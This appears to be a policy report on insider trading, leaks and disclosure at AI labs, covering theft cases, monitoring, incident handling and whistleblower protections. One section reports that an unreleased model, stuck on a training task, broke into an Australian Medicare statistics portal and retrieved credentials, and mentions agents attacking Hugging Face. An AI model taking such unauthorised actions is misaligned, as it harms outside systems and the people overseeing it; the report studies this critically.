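| Worrying behaviour | Copying files, quarrels, secret work for a competitor | Perhaps opening launch plans without a reason, often nothing at work |
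| Poor response by the employer | Ignoring the signs, or a humiliating dismissal | Ignoring small bets that break the rules |
| Act | Taking or damaging something at the lab | Placing a bet from a personal phone |

An engineer who likes her job and her employer could still be tempted by a bet that turns $10,000 into $50,000. Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," which may be true of spies but may not apply to employees who bet on inside information.

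CERT recorded dismissal as a source of stress in 375 incidents, more than any other source, and new money problems in only 33. Money problems may matter more than those counts suggest, because employers always know whom they dismissed but seldom know who is in debt.

A lab shouldn't use the stages to score its staff. Everyone in CERT's collection did something wrong, so the collection can't show how many honest people fit the same description. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had trouble with alcohol, but hardly anyone who drinks too much becomes a spy.

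Fraud is the closest match to insider betting, because the aim is money and the person often uses access they are supposed to have. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 frauds, mostly against financial organisations, including 67 by insiders. On average, the victims took almost 32 months to notice. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) gives a later figure of 42 months. In the 2012 study, audits uncovered 41% of the frauds, and software is known to have helped detect 6%. Managers' frauds lasted 33 months, against 18 for other staff, and did nearly twice as much damage. This is a good reason not to exempt executives from a lab's checks. Cummings and colleagues warn that their cases may not be typical, and detection software has improved since 2012.

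One of Miller's cases combined sabotage with trading. A systems administrator at a financial firm, who had complained about a smaller bonus, planted a program that damaged nearly 2,400 servers. Before it went off, the administrator bought put options that would gain value if the firm's share price fell. The attack cost the firm more than $3 million, but the share price didn't drop, and the administrator went to prison for more than seven years. Someone at a lab might instead bet on a delay first and then cause it.

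### Three cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had access to confidential designs for the company's AI data centres because he worked on their software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022. He copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had taken more than 1,000 files.

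Google didn't know about most of the warning signs. A Chinese start-up offered Ding a senior job in June 2022. He spent nearly five months in China that winter, and by May 2023 he was running his own start-up there.

Google first caught Ding uploading files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. The Wire China suggests that Google learned this from a tip. Google then searched his full network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

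In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet it went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with a large security team.

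Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of confidential files shortly before he resigned in January 2016. He then started a company that Uber bought. About a year after the downloads, a supplier accidentally sent Waymo, the successor to Google's project, a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's own, and Waymo sued Uber. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him the following January.

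OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors have charged one of the company's engineers, who is presumed innocent. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he had no permission to use the room, but cameras showed him near it about six times that month. Prosecutors say he had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI says its AI models helped trace the device to him. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September, two days before the discovery. OpenAI dismissed the engineer, and Law360 reports that he must stay in custody. The criminal complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

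### Why a bet is harder to see than a theft

In all three cases the company had something to find, such as an upload or a device behind a television. But an insider who trades may copy nothing. She could read the date "20 May" in a plan she is allowed to open, remember it, and place a bet from her own phone at home. Software that looks for unusual file transfers would not detect this.

A bet also takes only a few minutes, while the frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied lasted months or years, giving auditors many chances to notice them.

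Tips are even harder to detect. CERT's cases include 141 in which insiders sent information out by email and 42 in which they passed it on by word of mouth. Word of mouth probably accounts for a much larger share of actual leaks, since conversations usually aren't recorded.

The trader does leave a record on the exchange, but the lab has to connect that account to a member of staff.

### What a lab can monitor

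A lab can monitor prediction-market contracts about itself without intruding on anyone, and Silver's *Prediction Markets Permit Employees to Wager on Anything at Any Time* suggests that employers consider doing so. If the price of a contract about a release normally moves by 3 cents a day, software could alert a compliance officer whenever it moves by 15. The software should cover every contract about the lab, because if it covered only planned launches, anyone who saw its settings would learn the lab's plans.

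Someone also has to read the access logs. Compliance staff could check once a month who has opened the plans for unreleased models, and ask anyone without an obvious need to see them why they did. Google had a record of Ding's uploads but searched it only after other evidence against him came up.

Staff can also declare their trading accounts, crypto wallets and any bets on AI every quarter. Ding's false statement about deleting files shows that a declaration won't stop someone willing to lie, but a lab can easily check a declared Polymarket wallet against the public ledger.

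Brokers can send the lab copies of staff share trades, as they do for banks. These feeds cover only the accounts that staff have declared, and they reveal a lot about people's private finances. A lab could limit the feeds to staff with the most sensitive access, and have an outside firm pass on only trades in companies on the restricted list.

Colleagues may notice things that no software records, such as a boast about a winning bet. Employees detected 54% of the frauds in the study by Cummings and colleagues. Shaw and Sellers describe research on insider attacks against financial firms. In 31% of those cases, someone else, most often a coworker, knew of the insider's plans. Many coworkers say nothing because they fear ruining a colleague's career or suffering retaliation. A lab should therefore let staff report suspicions confidentially to someone outside their own management chain. It should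 also accept reports from outsiders, since other traders were the first to notice the suspicious bets in the Google search case.

A more aggressive method is to give different groups different release dates and see which date the market moves towards. This might quickly show which group the leak came from, but a lab should probably avoid it because it requires lying to staff, and a safety reviewer with a false date might plan the wrong amount of testing.

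AI labs have published fairly little about how they watch for misuse by insiders, and most of what they describe protects files. According to the Ding indictment, which contains one of the fuller accounts, Google logs file transfers to services such as Dropbox and compares badge scans with login locations. If an employee's badge opens a door in California while their account logs in from another country, an "Impossible Location Signal" alerts the security team. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two-person approval for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic said at the time that its new security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Neither company's measures would catch an engineer who remembers a confidential date and trades on it.

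### An inquiry, step by step

In this invented example, a lab plans to release a model on 20 May, and 140 people know the date. On the evening of 11 May, the price of a "released by 22 May" contract jumps from 22 cents to 61 cents in two hours. The price of "released by 30 June" barely moves, so traders seem to have learned something about the timing.

The compliance officer first looks for an innocent explanation. She searches news reports, social media, cloud partners' websites and public leaderboards for clues that appeared before the jump, and finds none. The public ledger shows that three new wallets set off the jump by spending a combined $18,000. She asks the security team to preserve the logs, then brings in a lawyer and an investigator who didn't know the launch date, since anyone who did is a possible source.

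Thirty of the 140 people work for other organisations, whose systems the lab can't search. The investigator finds that 12 of the 110 employees opened the launch plan in the two days before the first bet. Looking at those 12 first makes sense, but opening the plan is weak evidence, because the other 98 already knew the date and had no need to look it up.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leak came from one of the 140, rather than from a good guess or somebody not on the list, and that, if it did, there is a 60% chance that the source is among the 12. The chance that one of the 12 is responsible is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, or an average of 2.5% each, so any one of them is very probably innocent.

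The lab asks all 110 employees to update their declarations and say whether they have told anyone the date, because asking only the 12 would have marked them as suspects. One of the 12, an engineer, declares a Polymarket wallet that she uses to bet on football. She also opened the launch plan four times in those two days.

Before interviewing the engineer, the investigator reviews her access history and the wallet's trades. Google's first interview with Ding shows why this matters. He gave a plausible story, and Google didn't find his older uploads until three weeks later. The investigator asks the engineer why she opened the plan and whom she talked to about it, without accusing her. She says she was checking whether the launch clashed with her holiday. Her leave request supports this, and the wallet has never traded a contract about AI.

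The investigator's tone also matters. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who was dismissed for spying on other executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he blamed the rude and humiliating way its security staff had treated him.

The inquiry may stall at this point. The three wallets were funded from a cryptocurrency exchange abroad, which won't give a customer's name to a private company. Perhaps the source was a designer who mentioned the date to a flatmate a week earlier and has forgotten it. He had no reason to open the plan again, so the lab would never have found him through the logs. A lab under pressure to find a culprit might have fired the football fan.

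The lab can still limit the damage without naming anyone. It can remove access to the launch plan for people who no longer need it, or announce the date early.

### When to go to an exchange or the authorities

A lab can't find out on its own who owns an undeclared wallet, what an employee holds in an undeclared brokerage account, or what someone wrote on a personal phone, but regulators and prosecutors can demand records from exchanges, brokers and phone companies.

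The lab should contact the exchange as soon as it has ruled out an obvious public explanation, because the exchange may be able to freeze the winnings, as Kalshi did with the MrBeast editor. But a report made before the launch can leak the secret. If OpenAI told Polymarket that bets on a release by 22 May looked suspicious, anyone at Polymarket who read the message might guess that the date was right. A lab could instead report every unusual pattern in contracts about itself, including bets on the wrong date, so that no single report reveals much.

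A lab should refer a case to the CFTC, or to the SEC if it involves shares, when it can link a person to a suspicious trade, when the sums are large, or when the next step requires legal powers. It doesn't need proof of wrongdoing first. It should report suspected theft or bugging to the police or the FBI immediately. The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer nine days after the company found the recorder.

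Once the lab has decided to refer a case, it should consult the authorities before interviewing the suspect. An interview alerts a guilty person, who then has time to delete messages, move money or leave. Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing six days after signing his statement for Google, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

If the suspect is an executive, the board should hire outside lawyers to run the inquiry, because the compliance team may report to that person.

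### Privacy, employment law and trust

European data protection law restricts how a lab reuses data as well as what it collects. Gardner and colleagues point out that an insider-risk team may not be allowed to use data that another department gathered for a different purpose. A lab that keeps badge scans to secure its buildings can't assume it may use them to study who met whom before a bet. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a worker whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him beforehand.

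American law gives employers more freedom, but with limits. New York requires employers that monitor staff email, phone or internet use to give staff written notice. California generally forbids employers to ask staff to disclose their personal "social media", which the state defines so broadly that it might include a prediction-market account, but makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct. A lab in San Francisco therefore takes less legal risk if it asks for accounts during such an investigation than if it asks all staff every quarter, and it should take legal advice before making quarterly requests.

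Narrow monitoring can reduce misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag likely theft by staff. Recorded theft fell by about a fifth, and sales rose. But the software tracked the same transactions that staff were stealing from, and a lab can't see most of its employees' bets.

Evidence on workplace monitoring in general is less encouraging. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, combined results from 70 samples of workers. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied, more stressed and more likely to misbehave, and they performed no better. The correlations were about 0.1, so monitoring accounted for roughly 1% of the differences between workers. Some employers may have introduced monitoring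 because their staff were already misbehaving. Gardner and colleagues report that insiders misbehave less where staff feel their employer supports them, although a correlation can't show which causes which.

An AI lab has a particular reason to worry about losing its staff's trust, because it depends on researchers to share results and raise concerns. If researchers think opening a safety report could make them suspects, some will stop reading safety reports. The lab should tell staff what it logs and keep the logs out of performance reviews. It could also require two people to approve any search of a named person's records, and forbid investigators from using a betting inquiry to identify someone who reported a danger.

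Deleting logs sooner protects privacy but destroys evidence. If Google had kept its logs for only a year, it would have lost the record of Ding's first seven months of uploads. A lab could compromise by keeping detailed logs on its most sensitive files for several years and deleting other logs much sooner.

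## How should safety incidents be handled before they are public?

A lab should immediately tell whoever can limit the damage from a safety incident, even if it doesn't yet understand everything that happened. It should also ban everyone who knows about the incident from trading on it until it is public. The ban must never stop anyone from reporting a danger.

Safety incidents are harder to handle than product news, because a lab can keep a launch date secret for another month without hurting anybody. Keeping an incident secret may protect people for a time, since attackers could exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed, but it can also harm victims, who can't defend themselves against a problem they don't know about.

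### Who gains from an incident, or from hiding one?

Many employees could gain from a delay in announcing a safety incident, though few would cause one for money. Suppose an engineer plans to sell $1 million of her lab's shares next month, and news of an incident would cut the price by 5%. If the news comes out after the sale, she avoids a $50,000 loss. Even if she is honest, she shouldn't decide when the lab announces the incident.

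A 10b5-1 plan sets the date of a share sale in advance, but it doesn't remove the motive to delay news of an incident until after the sale. An executive whose shares will sell on the 1st could still argue for an announcement on the 3rd. Partly for this reason, the SEC now requires people who use these plans to act in good faith for as long as the plan runs. A lab could also leave the timing of the announcement to a director who has no sale due.

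Someone who has bet on an incident has a motive to cause one, or to let one happen by ignoring an alarm. One systems administrator bought put options before damaging his employer's servers. A lab should therefore ban staff from betting against its shares, and ask everyone who joins an incident response to declare any investments that the incident could affect.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

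In June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model the training task of finding out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

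The dates below are in Australian time. They come mainly from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with some details from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model broke into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach while reviewing old training runs | Some OpenAI staff |
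| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public | Still only OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team read the email | Some agency staff too |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and told Australia's signals intelligence agency | Two agencies |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials found out | Senior government |
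| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | Senior government |
| By 24 September | The government announced the breach, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported | Everyone |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but it now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

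The extra month didn't make the report accurate. In the email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but eighteen days later it said the model had retrieved some. An early report marked "preliminary" would have given the agency a month's head start. OpenAI could also have phoned the agency's head of security instead of emailing an inbox that staff checked once a day.

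For 43 days, people at OpenAI, and later in the Australian government, knew about an incident that the public did not. There is no public evidence that any of them traded on it. The documents show that government staff were worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready, rather than about trading. OpenAI and the government should have agreed on a date for the announcement.

The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out another delay, in which OpenAI disclosed its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it.

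### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the authorities much sooner about the weaknesses in cryptography that they had found separately in recent months. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they wrote that they had "promptly" told the US government and had consulted it on what to disclose and when.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the news reached the public. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, and it was unrelated to the secret weaknesses. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged faster upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies supported the call. The same day, officials said in a separate statement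 that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Over the next few days, Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity shares soared. The labs confirmed their findings on Saturday.

Between Wednesday and Saturday, outsiders knew something was wrong but had to guess what. People at the two labs and in the government knew much more, including that the weaknesses did not affect the newest US encryption standards. Inside information can be especially valuable after a partial announcement like this, because traders are already worried and will react strongly to the next news.

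The labs say they restricted access to the findings. Their statement doesn't mention a trading ban, and there is no public evidence that anyone who knew about the weaknesses traded on them. The labs are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. Those dates would help investigators decide which trades to check, so the labs should give them to the SEC and CFTC in confidence.

### What the new AI laws require

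Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but none makes the individual reports public.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips |
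| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The report goes to the state, not the public |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Authorities must protect confidential information |

The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified as a "critical safety incident" under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Finding a flaw in cryptography while testing a model doesn't fit the definition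 either.

If the 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final RAISE Act adopted some of California's key definitions, so the Act may not cover such a breach either.

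Fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. One million dollars is less than a millionth of the valuation OpenAI was seeking in December.

These laws also create new insiders in government. California can share incident reports with its legislature, the governor and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The largest developers must also regularly summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A trading ban should cover officials who read these reports and summaries just as it covers the lab's staff.

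### What a listed lab must tell investors

US law doesn't require a listed company to announce every important fact immediately, but Anthropic now has several duties that a private lab does not. Under Nasdaq's rules, a company should disclose important news promptly, though it may wait if it has a good reason and can keep the news confidential.

The SEC sets a firmer deadline for cybersecurity incidents. A company must disclose an important one within four business days of deciding that it is important. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The rule concerns the company's own systems and data, so it probably wouldn't apply if a lab's agent broke into somebody else's. Investors might still care about such a break-in, because the victim could sue the lab.

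A company's regular reports also must not mislead investors. In 2018, Google found a bug that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. It kept the bug quiet, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A lab would run a similar risk if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape its control when one already had.

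Regulation FD doesn't stop a lab from telling a government agency about an incident first.

### When should a lab tell the public?

When a lab should announce a safety flaw depends on how long the fix will take and whether users can protect themselves in the meantime. Suppose criminals have a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw on their own. If the lab announces it now, users can switch to something safer, but there is a 20% chance that criminals will work out the flaw and use it before users switch. If the fix will take ten days, keeping quiet is safer, because criminals have only about a 10% chance of finding the flaw in that time. If it will take 90 days, the chance is about 60%, so the lab should announce the flaw now. These numbers are invented, and a lab would rarely know the real ones, but the example shows why secrecy should have a time limit.

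| Approach | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure | The lab tells everyone as soon as it has confirmed the basic facts | People can protect themselves, or the danger is over |
| Staged disclosure | The lab first tells whoever can fix the problem, then the public, and publishes technical details last | A known organisation can fix the problem within days or weeks |
| Embargo with a trading ban | The lab tells a small group, and everyone in it agrees not to trade | A fix needs many organisations, and even a vague announcement could help attackers or cause panic |

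Staged disclosure would have suited the Medicare breach. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in mid-August, and the two could have told the public once the agency had fixed the flaw. Security researchers often work this way. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

The cryptographic weaknesses were a better case for an embargo, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years. But an embargo can't last that long. The first public statement should explain which systems are safe and how urgent the danger is, because traders and the public will otherwise rely on rumours.

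The trading ban has to cover more than the lab's own shares. For the cryptographic weaknesses, it should have included crypto-assets, cybersecurity companies and event contracts. The ban should also be broad enough that the list of restricted assets doesn't reveal where the flaw is.

### How confidentiality rules can silence warnings

A lab can discourage safety warnings without punishing anyone. If staff aren't sure whether a confidentiality rule covers a safety concern, many will say nothing, especially if they would lose valuable unvested shares by being fired. Penalties meant to stop staff from betting on inside information could therefore also keep them from reporting dangers.

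Until 2024, OpenAI put shares at risk more directly by requiring departing employees to promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, The Information reports. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former staff from it. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements broke federal law. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman about the same concern. The SEC hasn't said publicly whether it took any action.

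More recently, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. One says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Whoever is right, other staff may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. A lab can reduce that hesitation by writing down what staff may tell each evaluator.

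### Which reports does the law protect?

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced.

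Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC. A dangerous model isn't a securities violation in itself, though misleading investors about one could be. Other laws fill some of the gaps:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they report it only to a manager. It now covers Anthropic's staff.
- The Dodd-Frank Act gives stronger remedies, but only to people who have reported to the SEC.
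- A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation.
- SB 53 protects some staff at AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues.

SB 53 is the only one of these laws written for AI, and it has large gaps. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a salesperson who comes across a danger may not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law also doesn't protect staff who go to the press. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, an advocacy brief from 2025, said that AI staff had no dedicated protection and relied on patchy state laws. Those laws can still help,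 since about 45 states protect some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law, according to a lawyer quoted by Whistleblower Network News.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers misconduct and concerns about AI safety. Under the policy, employees and contractors can report anonymously and are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling OpenAI first. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Its section for the European Union says the law there may protect someone who goes public in limited cases, for example if the danger is imminent.

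Anthropic published a narrower whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the executive then in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned him. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that other, unpublished policies dealt with other misconduct. Four of the six major AI companies had published no complete policy.

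A promise in a company policy may be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that most US technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and that their contracts often say so. Reporting internally can also be risky. AIWI cites figures suggesting that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95% of people in retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the figures don't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. Some of the difference may also arise because employers can't punish people whose reports they never hear about.

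### An exception for whistleblowers

Every trading policy at a lab should include an exception for people who report a danger. It could read:

> You may report a danger or a possible breach of the law to any public authority, or through the lab's own channels. You may use confidential information to do so. You do not need permission, and you do not have to tell the lab. We will not treat your report as a tip, even if it moves a market. You may not trade or bet on what you know, or help anyone else do so, until the information is public. If you already hold an investment that the news could affect, you should still report the danger but leave the investment unchanged. You may keep any reward that a public authority pays you.

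US law allows whistleblowers to make money by reporting. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects. On a $20 million penalty, that would be $2 million to $6 million. The CFTC has a similar program. These rewards are for giving information to the authorities, whereas someone who bets on the information profits by keeping it from other traders.

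The clause doesn't cover journalists, and a lab may have other rules about talking to them. But the lab shouldn't use its trading policy to punish a researcher who warns a reporter and gains nothing from doing so, because that isn't tipping.

### Whistleblowers who own shares or have placed bets

Most whistleblowers at a lab will own some of its shares, so they will lose money if their warning pushes the price down. This makes the warning more credible, but it also tempts them to sell before they report. Suppose a researcher sells $300,000 of shares on Monday, reports a danger to the SEC on Tuesday, and the price falls 10% when the news comes out. He has avoided a loss of $30,000 by trading on inside information, and his report doesn't excuse the sale. He should have waited to sell until the news was public.

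A whistleblower who has bet against the lab is harder to trust, because she gains if people believe her and might exaggerate the danger. But the danger could still be real, so the lab should investigate it first, on the evidence, and have different people look into the bet.

A lab could also use an inquiry into someone's trades as a pretext for punishing them for reporting a danger. Outside lawyers should therefore handle any trading case against a person who has made such a report, and the penalty should be the same as for anyone else who made the same trade. The lab can ask people who report internally to disclose any investments that could gain from the news, and let them do so anonymously. It shouldn't require this of people who go to the SEC, because doing so could violate Rule 21F-17.
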